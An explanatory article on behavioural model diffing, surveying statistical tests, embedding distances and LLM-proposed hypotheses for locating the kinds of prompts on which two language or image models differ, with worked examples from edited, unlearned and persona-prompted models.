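# Behavioural model diffing: finding the kinds of prompts on which two generative models differ

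## Why compare two models prompt by prompt

Behavioural model diffing compares the outputs of two generative models to find systematic differences between them and the kinds of prompts on which those differences appear. A generative model is a program that produces new text or images in response to an input, called the prompt. Examples include the model behind a chatbot and image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The word "diffing" comes from software, where a diff lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program so the programmer doesn't have to reread the whole program. The language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind draws the same analogy for models, saying that it can be easier to study what changed between two of them than to study either one from scratch.

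A language model rarely has one fixed answer to a prompt. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words and the software draws one, until the text is complete. Each output is therefore a sample, and a second run can give a different one, so anyone who reads only one may mistake a chance result for the model's typical behaviour. Reading more outputs helps, although it is not obvious what to look for. A participant in *Beyond One Output* (2026), which examines how people judge the range of a model's outputs, imagined asking for stories about a boy and his pet and getting many plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Text has no agreed unit of variation that would settle whether those stories are similar.

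Any comparison also depends on the prompt distribution, meaning how often the models receive each kind of prompt. A homework website and a law firm send very different prompts, so two models can look interchangeable to one of them but not to the other.

### Equal averages, different models

Developers usually compare models by running both on the same questions, counting the correct answers and publishing the totals. For example, a test might have 1,000 questions in ten prompt families, which are sets of prompts that share a topic or another property.

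| Prompt family | Questions | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Each of the other eight | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |

A and B have equal totals, but a history teacher would still have a clear reason to choose one over the other. Luck typically moves a score on 100 questions by three to five points, so a gap of 40 is far too large to be luck. The totals don't show the two gaps because they cancel exactly.

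A total score can also hide a difference that affects only a small share of the questions. Suppose B matched A everywhere except in history, where it was still 40 points behind. If history made up a tenth of the test, B's total would be four points lower. If it made up a hundredth, the gap would be 0.4 points, which nobody would notice because chance alone moves a score of 70 per cent on 1,000 questions by about 1.4 points.

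Even in the eight tied families, A and B may not get the same 70 questions right. They could share as few as 40. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared real models' recorded answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models with comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16 to 66 per cent of the questions. Among models that scored above 60 per cent, the range was 16 to 38 per cent. The prompts were fixed and the answers were generated without random sampling, so sampling noise didn't cause the differences. However, a disagreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements are concentrated in particular topics or spread across the test.

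Models with nearly equal overall accuracy can differ widely on particular kinds of prompts. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) sorted 46,000 test questions by the skills needed to answer them. Three leading models of that year, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had overall accuracies within 0.4 per cent of one another. But Gemini was 18 per cent more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass, and 19 per cent less accurate at applying constitutional law.

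Many differences between models don't involve right or wrong answers. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of two image generators, one of which draws a woman whenever the prompt contains the word "person" while the other draws a man. Each picture might be excellent, so a quality score would not reflect the difference.

### Whether, how and where

Three questions about two models are easily confused: whether they differ at all, how their outputs differ, and on which prompts they differ. Much of the work on comparing models addresses only the first, by measuring a single distance between two whole models.

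Such distances usually rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, computed by a separate neural network in such a way that similar items lie close together. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, gave the same 10,000 prompts, drawn from 13 public benchmarks, to 32 language models. They collected one response per model and prompt and turned each response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the embeddings of two models' responses to prompt $i$, the distance between the models is

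$$D(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i - b_i \rVert, \qquad N = 10{,}000.$$

The distance between two models is the average distance between their responses to each prompt. The researchers used the distances between all pairs of models to draw a map. Models from the same product line tended to be close together, and for 21 of the 32 models the nearest neighbour came from the same line. GPT-2, from 2019, was far from all the others, at an average distance of about 88.5, whereas the closest pair on the map, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, were about 6.8 apart. The pattern was similar when the researchers used three other embedding networks.

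This is decent evidence about whether two models differ, but Qiao and colleagues raise two cautions. Each model gives only one response per prompt, so part of every distance is sampling variation, and two models that lie close together may simply make the same mistakes.

The map cannot show on which prompts two models differ, because averaging discards that information. Suppose the responses of two models lie 10 units apart in history and chemistry and coincide in the other eight families. Their average distance is 2, the same as for two models that lie 2 units apart on every prompt. The lost information can be substantial. In a second analysis, which compared responses word fragment by word fragment, one pattern accounted for 63 per cent of the variation from prompt to prompt in how the models disagreed.

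*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) maps models in another way, by the probability that each assigns to a fixed set of responses. Related models again form coherent regions, and a model's position on this map also summarises the whole set of responses at once.

To answer "where", someone has to divide the prompts into families before averaging. Some test sets come with topic labels. Where there are none, researchers often embed the prompts and let a clustering algorithm, a procedure that sorts items into groups by similarity, find the families. The most common one is k-means:

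1. Choose a number of groups, k, and place k centres among the embeddings, for instance at random.
2. Assign every prompt to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its prompts, go back to step 2, and stop once the assignments no longer change.

### From collections of text to pairs of models

Work on the "how" question began separately, with collections of text in general. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) set out to find a short description, such as "is military-related", that is more often true of one collection than of another. They gave a proposer, the language model GPT-3, five samples from each collection and had it complete a sentence about how the groups differ. Repeating this with different samples produced 60 candidate descriptions. A good description lets a reader tell which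 text came from which collection, so a second language model, the verifier, tested every candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection.

The researchers tried this on 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described. A mid-sized GPT-3 with no verifier and no extra training came close to the human description in 7 per cent of cases. Training and a verifier raised that to 61 per cent, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76 per cent. Later methods still separate the proposer from the verifier, because a proposer working from ten texts will produce many descriptions that don't hold for other texts.

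The verifier was an early form of LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a description fits a response or which of two responses is better. Judges are cheap and fast, but less consistent than they seem. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the identical set-up. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2 per cent of prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

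This instability matters more for prompt-by-prompt comparison than for leaderboards. The noise cancels across prompts in a ranking, but a single verdict on a single prompt is weak evidence of where two models differ. A rerun changed the verdict on 43.4 per cent of the prompts that had been exact ties, but on only about one in twenty of those with a clear winner.

A year after the first system, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that let the user state what kind of difference to look for. The system searched for differences in one half of each collection, and human raters checked a selection of its findings on the other half. In model diffing, the second half corresponds to held-out prompts, which are used to test a difference but not to find it. Without them, a description may fit only chance features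 of the examples that suggested it.

Their 675 test problems already included comparisons between language models. One problem involved two models trained on different datasets to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It compared the questions that only the first model got right with those that only the second got right. The two sets differed in how much informal language, such as slang, they contained. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 a perfect split, the automatic verifier scored this difference at 0.24 on the half of the data used for the search. Human raters still found a difference on the held-out half, but scored it at only 0.08.

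*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to images with a system called VisDiff. It captions 20 images from each set, has GPT-4 propose differences based on the captions, and ranks the proposals with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space. On the hardest of the paper's test sets, the top proposal was correct 61 per cent of the time.

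They used VisDiff on pairs of models in two ways, and the contrast is instructive. One pair consisted of image classifiers, a version of CLIP and an older design called ResNet, with similar overall accuracies of 72 and 75 per cent. Here the researchers compared inputs, setting the images that only CLIP classified correctly against the rest, so the descriptions answered "where". CLIP did better on close-ups of everyday objects and on images with brand names or labels. On tobacco shops it scored 96 per cent against ResNet's 50, and the images it alone got right tended to show a sign hanging from the building. (CLIP, in another size, also did the ranking, so the descriptions may lean towards things that CLIP represents well.)

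The other pair was versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion. Here the researchers compared outputs and described how they differed. Version 2 produced more vivid colours and more pictures with frames or borders. They proposed these differences from one set of prompts and confirmed the colour shift on another, where average saturation was 97.96 for version 2 and 93.49 for version 1. These averages pool all the prompts, so they don't show whether the colours changed everywhere or mainly in certain kinds of picture, such as landscapes. Sorting the prompts by which model was right would not help, because a request for a landscape has no single correct output.

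Later methods compared pairs of models directly. In 2025, Dunlap and several of the same co-authors published one such method, VibeCheck, which describes how language models differ in qualities such as tone. These methods are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of the true differences between two real models. One remedy is to test whether a method can detect a known behaviour that researchers have deliberately given to a model, called a model organism.

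In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared a model from an earlier study, trained to assume its user is female, with the original model on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Neither of the two methods they tried found the assumption, because the model never stated it in its responses to those prompts. Comparing internal activations, the numbers a network computes between prompt and output, might have revealed it. However, this requires access to the inside of both models, which companies with closed models seldom grant, while behavioural diffing needs only the outputs.

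### Who makes these comparisons, and what for

One use of prompt-by-prompt comparison is to check a new release. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a more recent preview version and found undocumented changes in style. The share of responses with a table rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent. Tests of knowledge or reasoning would not normally measure these changes. Google DeepMind's team suggests the same kind of check for choosing between release candidates and for finding out how a particular set of training data changed a model.

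Training or editing a model often has side effects that are hard to test for because nobody knows in advance what they will be. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) rewrote ten facts in Llama 3 by altering its weights directly. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but in free text the edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it routinely described entertainers as political figures.

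Pope and colleagues also examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality and values revealed no difference that survived testing. Prompts that asked the model to complete sentences about people and other named subjects did reveal differences that survived testing. The retrained model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got roles wrong. The damage was mild, but an auditor who used only the personality prompts would have missed it.

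People choosing a model have the most direct interest in knowing on which prompts models differ. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights*, sending each question to the model strongest in the relevant skills raised accuracy by 3 per cent across 12 datasets. Users also vary in what they ask and how they write. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) used each person's topics and style to predict their ranking of a set of models. These predictions had 12 to 35 per cent less error, depending on the rating system, than using the average ranking for everyone.

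When researchers use language models to label data, their choice of model can change a finding. Yang and Wang had eight language models rescore pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme, which human graders had originally scored. All eight sets of scores indicated that the programme worked, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using the human scores. In a second study, on how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, some models reproduced the original result and others reversed it.

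## What counts as a difference, and what counts as a family of prompts

A conditional difference is a difference between the outputs two models tend to give to the same prompt. Let $P(x \mid t)$ be the probability that model A responds to prompt $t$ with output $x$, and let $Q(x \mid t)$ be the same probability for model B. The models differ at $t$ if their output distributions differ, $P(\cdot \mid t) \neq Q(\cdot \mid t)$, meaning that at least one output is more likely from one model than from the other.

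For a prompt family $c$, Pope and colleagues average each model's distribution over the prompts in the family:

$$P(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t \in c} P(x \mid t), \qquad Q(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t \in c} Q(x \mid t).$$

Like a total score, this average can hide differences that cancel. Suppose a family consists of two yes-or-no questions. A answers yes to the first and no to the second, and B does the reverse. The models disagree on every prompt, yet both averages are half yes and half no. Comparing the models on each prompt and then averaging the distances avoids this problem. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this to test whether an online service runs the model it advertises.

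Both models must also receive the same mix of prompts. If A's responses came from programmers' chats and B's from students' chats, the two collections would differ even if the models were identical. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) warns more generally that a standard test on input-output pairs may detect a difference that comes only from the inputs. Lotfian and colleagues point out that when the prompts match, any difference between the two sets of pairs must come from the models.

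The definition is too easy to satisfy if taken literally. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code, then compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's. Their test detected a change more than half the time, even when the model had made only one pass through the code. Two real models therefore probably differ at least slightly on most prompts, so it is more useful to ask how much they differ and in what respect.

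### What one pair of responses can show

Because every output is a sample, two responses can differ even when the models are identical. For example, if A gives the hero of each story one of four equally likely names, and B is a copy of A, their heroes will have different names three times in four.

Some evaluators avoid sampling randomness by always taking the most likely next token (a word or word fragment). Gao and colleagues object that this checks only whether the models share the same most likely token, while many users see samples from the whole distribution.

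Repeatedly sampling responses to the same prompt gives an estimate of $P(\cdot \mid t)$ without any assumption about other prompts, but detecting a difference this way can take many responses. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4 per cent against altered versions of a model, such as compressed or watermarked ones, with an average of 10 responses per prompt on 25 prompts. It used 250 responses from each model to give one yes-or-no answer about all 25 prompts together.

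Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation, which makes it possible to work out what extra samples buy. Let $V_{\text{data}}$ be the variance of the true score gap from prompt to prompt, and $V_{\text{pred}}$ the variance of the observed gap between reruns of the same prompt. With $N$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt from each model, the average gap has variance

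$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{pred}}}{K}\right).$$

Extra responses shrink only the second term, but that can still help a lot. In one comparison of two training runs on a benchmark of 500 software tasks, Wang found that the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from sampling, so $V_{\text{pred}}$ was about 36 times $V_{\text{data}}$. Taking 36 responses per task instead of one would cut the total error to roughly a quarter.

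$V_{\text{data}}$ measures how much the gap between the models depends on the prompt. That makes it the quantity to find in model diffing, although it is a nuisance for a leaderboard.

An alternative that needs fewer responses is pooling, which takes one response to each of many similar prompts. The result then applies to more than one wording, but only if the models differ by a similar amount across the pool. *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) estimates the difference at one input by giving nearby inputs more weight. A wide neighbourhood includes inputs where the difference is larger or smaller, which biases the estimate, while a narrow one leaves too little data. When inputs have four or more dimensions, the bias shrinks more slowly than the random error as data accumulates, and prompt embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions.

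### What each measure leaves out

A difference in correctness is the gap between the two models' success rates when every output is marked right or wrong. If A answers "Paris" and B writes a paragraph that reaches the same answer, the gap is zero. It is also zero if both models are wrong in different ways.

Preference covers questions with no single right answer. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a language model to read a prompt and give every model $m$ a score $\theta_m(t)$ for that prompt. The predicted chance that a person prefers B's response to A's is

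$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_B(t)-\theta_A(t))}}.$$

They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' responses. On 41,507 other votes, the ordinary leaderboard predicted visitors' choices somewhat better than a coin flip, and letting the scores depend on the prompt added an improvement several times as large. This is strong evidence that preferences between models vary with the prompt. But collecting enough votes for one narrow family of prompts is slow. Database queries in SQL make up 0.6 per cent of the site's prompts, so getting the 3,000 to 5,000 votes needed for a stable SQL ranking would require around a million votes overall.

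A preference score also leaves out the reason for the vote. If half the voters like B's long answers and half dislike them, the result is a tie, although the models behave very differently. A clear win may mostly reflect style. People prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, so *RSI Arena* (2026) adjusts its ratings for length and formatting. Replacing the voters with an LLM judge raises the same problems.

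Researchers can instead name a trait, such as "contains a table", and compare how often each model's responses have it. The result is easy to read, but it covers only the trait they thought to name.

Embedding distance needs no such choice in advance, although it misses whatever the embedding network doesn't represent. Part of the distance is also sampling variation, so Yan and Zhang's conditional energy distance subtracts each model's own spread:

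$$E^2(t) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are the embeddings of two independent responses from A to prompt $t$, $Y$ and $Y'$ are the corresponding embeddings for B, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many draws. $E^2(t)$ is zero exactly when the two models' embeddings have the same distribution.

This measure can distinguish two models that give the same response on average but differ in how much their responses vary. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and A always produces 0 while B produces −1 or 1 with equal chance. Both average 0, so comparing average embeddings shows no difference. But a response from A is always 1 away from a response from B, while two responses from A are 0 apart and two from B are 1 apart on average. That gives $E^2 = 2 - 0 - 1 = 1$. If A were a copy of B, the result would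 be $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$.

Gao and colleagues use a related distance built on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two items as an inner product of their features. The kernel determines what counts as a difference:

- One that registers only whether an answer is right reproduces the correctness measure.
- One that registers only exact matches can in principle detect any difference, but long responses almost never repeat exactly, so it needs enormous samples.
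- The one they chose counts the positions at which two responses have the same token.

Two correct answers in different words are therefore identical under the first kernel and different under the other two, and an embedding might place them close together. All of these results are valid, but a reported difference means little without the measure used to find it.

### Probability assigned to a fixed text

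A language model can also score text that it didn't write, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. Comparing two models' scores for the same text involves no random sampling of responses. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) did this for texts without prompts, and *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* extended it to responses given prompts. The quantity behind both maps is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a single prompt is

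$$\mathrm{KL}(P, Q \mid t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(\cdot \mid t)}\left[\log \frac{P(x \mid t)}{Q(x \mid t)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of A from B measures how much more probable A's typical responses are under A than under B. The maps use a fixed set of responses to approximate the average of this divergence over prompts. The approximation assumes that both models are close to whatever produced those responses.

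An early attempt to find where two models' probabilities diverge was Model-diff. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-diff*, wanted to avoid benchmarks, which contain only the kinds of input that somebody thought of, so they had the models supply the texts. For each text they computed

$$D = \mathrm{NLL}_A - \mathrm{NLL}_B,$$

where NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is low for text that a model considers probable. A negative $D$ means the text is more probable under A. The method has four steps:

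1. Start from random tokens and change them repeatedly until A assigns the text a fairly low NLL. The very lowest values belong to meaningless repetition, so the researchers set a range that excludes them. They then reweight the sample so that every text in the range counts equally.
2. Score A's texts with B and record $D$ for each.
3. Do the same with texts sampled from B.
4. Put the two sets of counts on a common scale, and read the texts at which $D$ is most extreme.

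They first tried it on a toy problem with sequences of eight digits, where they could check all 100 million possibilities, and the sampled proportions came close to the true ones. They then compared the small and medium versions of GPT-2 on texts of 25 tokens. Nearly every text sampled from one version was less probable under the other. The largest gaps involved database text where the small model gave the higher probability, and text about media decoders and PCIe, a standard for connecting computer parts, where the medium model did.

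Those topics show where the models differ, but only to a limited extent. The texts were short, and the method scored each one whole, without dividing it into a prompt and a response. Sampling from one model also favours texts that happen to be probable under that model, so the sampling itself probably caused some of the mutual disagreement. BehaviorBox, a later method, instead looks for probability gaps in existing text.

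Measures that compare the probabilities two models assign to the same text don't capture what the models would write. The probabilities may differ greatly for a sentence that neither model would ever produce. These measures also require access to the probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold.

### Ways to draw a family

The most familiar families of prompts share a topic, such as chemistry. Prompts can also share a task, such as summarising, whatever the text is about. They can also be alike in form, which includes length, spelling and language. A family may also be the prompts that get a certain response, such as all those that one model refuses to answer.

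How large a difference looks depends on how the prompts are grouped into families. Suppose 2 per cent of prompts on every topic contain spelling mistakes, and on those prompts alone B refuses 50 percentage points more often than A. Grouping by topic then shows a one-point gap on every topic, which looks like a slight general tendency, while grouping by spelling shows the full 50-point gap. Clustering prompts by their embeddings is unlikely to find this family. Pope and colleagues, for example, want each cluster to share a topic or intent while the wording varies, which suits their purpose but scatters the misspelled prompts across clusters.

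To confirm that spelling is responsible, a researcher can add spelling mistakes to clean prompts and see whether the gap between the models changes. (Some experiments plant such a trigger in a model to see whether a search method finds it.) Almost any edit changes a model's outputs somewhat, so the comparison needs a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether a targeted edit changes one model's outputs more than baseline edits to the same prompts do. A researcher comparing two models can likewise test whether adding spelling mistakes changes the gap between them more than baseline edits do.

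Defining a family by the models' responses can create a false difference. If two identical models, A and B, each refuse at random 10 per cent of the time on every prompt, then on the prompts that A refused, the recorded refusal rates will be 100 per cent for A and about 10 per cent for B. With fresh responses to the same prompts, A's rate would return to about 10 per cent. So the responses used to define a family can't also be used as evidence that the models differ on it.

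A family may also contain a single prompt. The definition still works, since the average over one prompt is just $P(x \mid t)$, but there are no other prompts to pool, so more evidence can come only from repeated sampling. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable test for two versions of a prompt sent to one model, and it works equally well for one prompt sent to two models. The test measures the distance between two sets of $k$ responses, one from each model, then repeatedly shuffles all $2k$ responses between the sets and measures the distance again. If few shuffles produce a distance as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

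Even a convincing difference on a single prompt may depend on the prompt's exact wording. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) deals with a similar problem by comparing the responses to a changed prompt with those to a set of harmless rewordings of the original. In model diffing, one can similarly widen the one-prompt family to include rewordings of the prompt and check whether the models still differ.

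### The model swap as a treatment

Medical statistics offers a useful way to think about location. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, give the example of comparing outcomes for treated and untreated people with the same characteristics, which statisticians call covariates. In model diffing, the treatment is replacing A with B, and the prompt is the covariate. Choose a score $f(x)$, such as 1 if the response contains a table and 0 otherwise. The effect of the swap at prompt $t$ is

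$$\tau(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q(\cdot \mid t)}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(\cdot \mid t)}[f(x)].$$

Finding where two models differ then means finding subgroups of prompts with unequal effects.

A difference present on every prompt has no location in this sense. If B adds a table 10 points more often than A whatever the prompt, $\tau$ is constant. To show that a difference belongs to one family, the researcher therefore has to measure the effect outside that family too, even if the effect within it is large. Pope and colleagues gave a model one of 36 personas through an added instruction and compared it with the unmodified model. On average, they found a difference that passed testing in 34.6 of the 35 prompt families unrelated to the persona, so someone who looked at only one family could have mistaken a general change for a local one.

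Descriptions that originated in one family of prompts also distinguished the models' outputs in other families. Pope and colleagues measured this by AUC, the chance that a score based on the description ranks a random output of one model above a random output of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The average AUC was 0.94 in the family where a description originated and 0.88 in the others.

Whether the difference between two models varies across families of prompts can also depend on the scale used to measure it. If B refuses twice as often as A on every family, the ratio is constant, but the gap is one percentage point where A refuses 1 per cent of prompts and 20 points where A refuses 20 per cent.

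Model diffing has a big advantage over medicine because the same prompt can go to both models as often as the budget allows, whereas, as Wang notes, nobody can undo a medical treatment to get another independent sample. Subgroup analysis can still produce false findings, though. When no differences exist, testing 20 independent families at the 5 per cent level gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one false finding.

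### Testing for a difference at a particular prompt

Statisticians call the general problem conditional two-sample testing. The null hypothesis is that $P(\cdot \mid t) = Q(\cdot \mid t)$ for essentially every prompt $t$ that could occur. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) relates this to conditional independence, which here would mean that once the prompt is known, the response gives no further information about which model wrote it.

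Most such tests are global, meaning they return one answer for all prompts together. Moskvichev and colleagues distinguish measures that average the difference according to how often each input occurs from one that compares the two input-output relationships without weighting by frequency. A family as rare as SQL queries would hardly affect the frequency-weighted measures.

A local test returns the set of prompts at which the models differ. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, build one from confidence bounds. Applied to two models, it would run as follows:

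1. Represent each response by a list of features. Let $m_A(t)$ and $m_B(t)$ be the true average features of the two models' responses to $t$.
2. From A's recorded prompts and responses, fit an estimate $\hat m_A(t)$ with an error bound $b_A(t)$. With probability at least $1-\delta_A$, the estimate must lie within the bound of the truth at all prompts simultaneously. Do the same for B.
3. Report a difference at $t$ if

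$$\lVert \hat m_A(t) - \hat m_B(t) \rVert > b_A(t) + b_B(t).$$

If the true averages are equal at $t$ and both bounds hold, each estimate lies within its bound of the same point, so the estimates can't be further apart than the sum of the bounds. A false report can therefore occur only if one of the bounds fails, which happens with probability at most $\delta_A + \delta_B$. Setting both to 0.025 keeps the chance of reporting any false location, among all prompts, to at most 5 per cent. If the features come from a suitable kernel, equal averages also imply equal distributions.

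The estimates come from kernel ridge regression, which predicts the average response at one input from the responses at similar inputs. Where there are few similar inputs, the bound is too wide for the test to detect a difference. In simulations with two-dimensional inputs, the test was better than a global test at detecting a difference confined to a rarely sampled region. Its guarantee depends on constants that are unknown in practice, so Massiani and colleagues replace the theoretical bounds with resampling estimates, which are tighter but heuristic.

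*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2018) describes a method without such constants. A model is trained to estimate the probability that a data point came from one of two samples, and the method looks for points where this probability differs from that sample's overall share of the data. Shuffling the sample labels shows how large a difference chance would produce, and a correction accounts for the number of points tested. The paper uses this method to find where galaxies with high and low star-formation rates differ, based on seven measurements of shape. For language models, a data point would be a prompt and its response, and the task would be to estimate which model wrote the response.

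Every local test needs assumptions about prompts that nobody has sent. Massiani and colleagues cite a proof that no useful conditional test can detect every possible difference, because the models might differ only where there is no data. Their own test assumes that average responses change smoothly from one input to the next, which a model that reacts to a single misspelled word would violate. High-dimensional embeddings make testing harder, though perhaps less than their size suggests. Kim and colleagues show that the performance of some regression methods depends on the number of ways in which the data vary, and prompts may vary in far fewer ways than an embedding has dimensions.

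## Grouping the prompts first, then comparing the models in each group

A local test can find prompts on which two models differ, but someone still has to work out what those prompts have in common and how the responses differ. Both are easier if the prompts are grouped before the comparison starts. Pope and colleagues took this approach to get their findings on edited and retrained models. Their method sorts prompts by topic, describes one difference per group in plain language, and tests each description on held-out prompts from the same group.

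### From a bank of prompts to a tested description

The prompts came from three existing collections. Persona has 135 categories, such as agreeableness or interest in science, with 1,000 statements in each, and the model has to say whether it would make each statement. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a common misconception, for instance about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. BOLD has the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences about professions, religions and other social categories, and the model has to finish each sentence.

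Call the original model A and the altered one B. The comparison then has six steps:

1. Embed every prompt and sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means. BOLD gave 50 clusters and TruthfulQA 15. Persona's own categories served as its clusters.
2. Send every prompt to both models with the same sampling settings, and cut the responses off at 112 tokens.
3. Divide the prompts in each cluster into one set for finding a difference and one for testing it.
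4. Show a strong language model, GPT-5, about 20 pairs of responses from the first set. Ask it to describe in at most 100 words how A's responses differ from B's, with more attention to content than to style. The answer is the cluster's hypothesis.
5. Show a cheaper language model, the scorer, this hypothesis and one held-out prompt with its response, but not the name of the model that wrote it. The scorer returns a number from 0 (certainly B) to 100 (certainly A). Repeat this for 80 to 400 held-out responses, half from each model.
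6. Test whether A's responses score higher than B's, using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to limit the share of false findings across all the clusters.

A language model then summarises the hypotheses that passed, though nobody tests the summary. Generating and testing each hypothesis costs about nine cents in fees.

Step 3 splits the prompts rather than the individual responses, because two responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If responses to one prompt appeared in both sets, a description of that prompt's quirks could pass the test.

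A hypothesis that passes helps the scorer tell the models apart, but every clause of it may not be true. The hypotheses often combine several differences in tone, stance and content, and one accurate clause may be enough for the whole hypothesis to pass.

### Is the difference local or general?

The strength of a hypothesis is its AUC. Suppose the scorer gives three responses from A the scores 80, 60 and 40, and three from B the scores 50, 30 and 20. A's response scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

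The within-cluster AUC uses held-out responses from the cluster where the hypothesis originated, and the cross-cluster AUC applies the same hypothesis to responses from the other clusters. If the models differ in the same way everywhere, the hypothesis works everywhere and the two AUCs are close. If the difference exists only in the original cluster, the cross-cluster AUC falls towards 0.5.

Two hypotheses about one pair of models show the contrast. B was a version of Llama trained on another model's written reasoning. On statements about narcissism, B analysed the terms step by step, while A bluntly agreed or disagreed. This description had an AUC of 0.90 within its cluster and 0.87 across the others, so the difference wasn't limited to statements about narcissism. On statements opposing LGBTQ rights, A sometimes repeated derogatory arguments and B didn't. That description had an AUC of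 0.73 within its cluster but only 0.56 across the others.

However, the gap depends on the wording of the description as well as on the models. One hypothesis about the model with ten edited facts was that it recast entertainers as political figures. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.88 within its cluster but 0.56 across clusters, because it mentioned entertainers and so was of little use on other topics. The model's drift towards Soviet and Eastern European politics was broader than these scores suggest, since a hypothesis from a cluster on culture and sport described it too.

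The cross-cluster figure is also an average, so a value of 0.55 could come from a slight difference in all the other clusters or a large difference in a few. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate figure for each cluster.

Selection also widens the gap a little. The reported within-cluster averages cover only hypotheses that passed, and a hypothesis is more likely to pass when its sample happens to favour it. Selection doesn't use the responses from other clusters, so it doesn't inflate their scores in this way. The effect hardly matters for a gap of 0.3, but it could account for much of a gap of 0.04.

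### Finding planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested the method on known differences by instructing a Gemini model to adopt each of the 36 personas mentioned earlier and running the comparison four times. The prompts came from the 36 matching Persona categories, but the results count only the 35 off-target categories, those for personas other than the one the model was given.

A Hindu persona, for example, had to be detected from answers on other subjects. When both models were asked whether they would say that same-sex attraction is natural, the plain model referred to current scientific understanding, while the model with the persona discussed the Vedas and dharma. The resulting hypothesis described a "Hindu-dharma lens".

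As noted earlier, nearly every category produced a hypothesis that passed, with an average AUC of 0.94 within clusters and 0.88 across them. Another language model judged whether each hypothesis described the planted persona. On average it did so in 65 per cent of the off-target categories, and at least one category recovered the persona in every run. The 65 per cent is the more informative figure. One match in 35 is a low bar, since an off-target category can be close to the planted persona, as wanting powerful positions is to wanting power, and the judge agreed with two human raters on only 83 and 77 per cent of a sample. (The raters agreed with each other on 77 per cent.)

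Recovery varied a lot between personas. The persona interested in influencing the world showed up in 88 per cent of off-target categories, but the one opposed to LGBTQ rights showed up in only 10 per cent, probably because the model tended to avoid adopting that persona. Prompts about LGBTQ rights still exposed other personas 87 per cent of the time, which was among the highest rates. Including contentious subjects in a prompt bank therefore helps even when nobody expects the models to differ on them.

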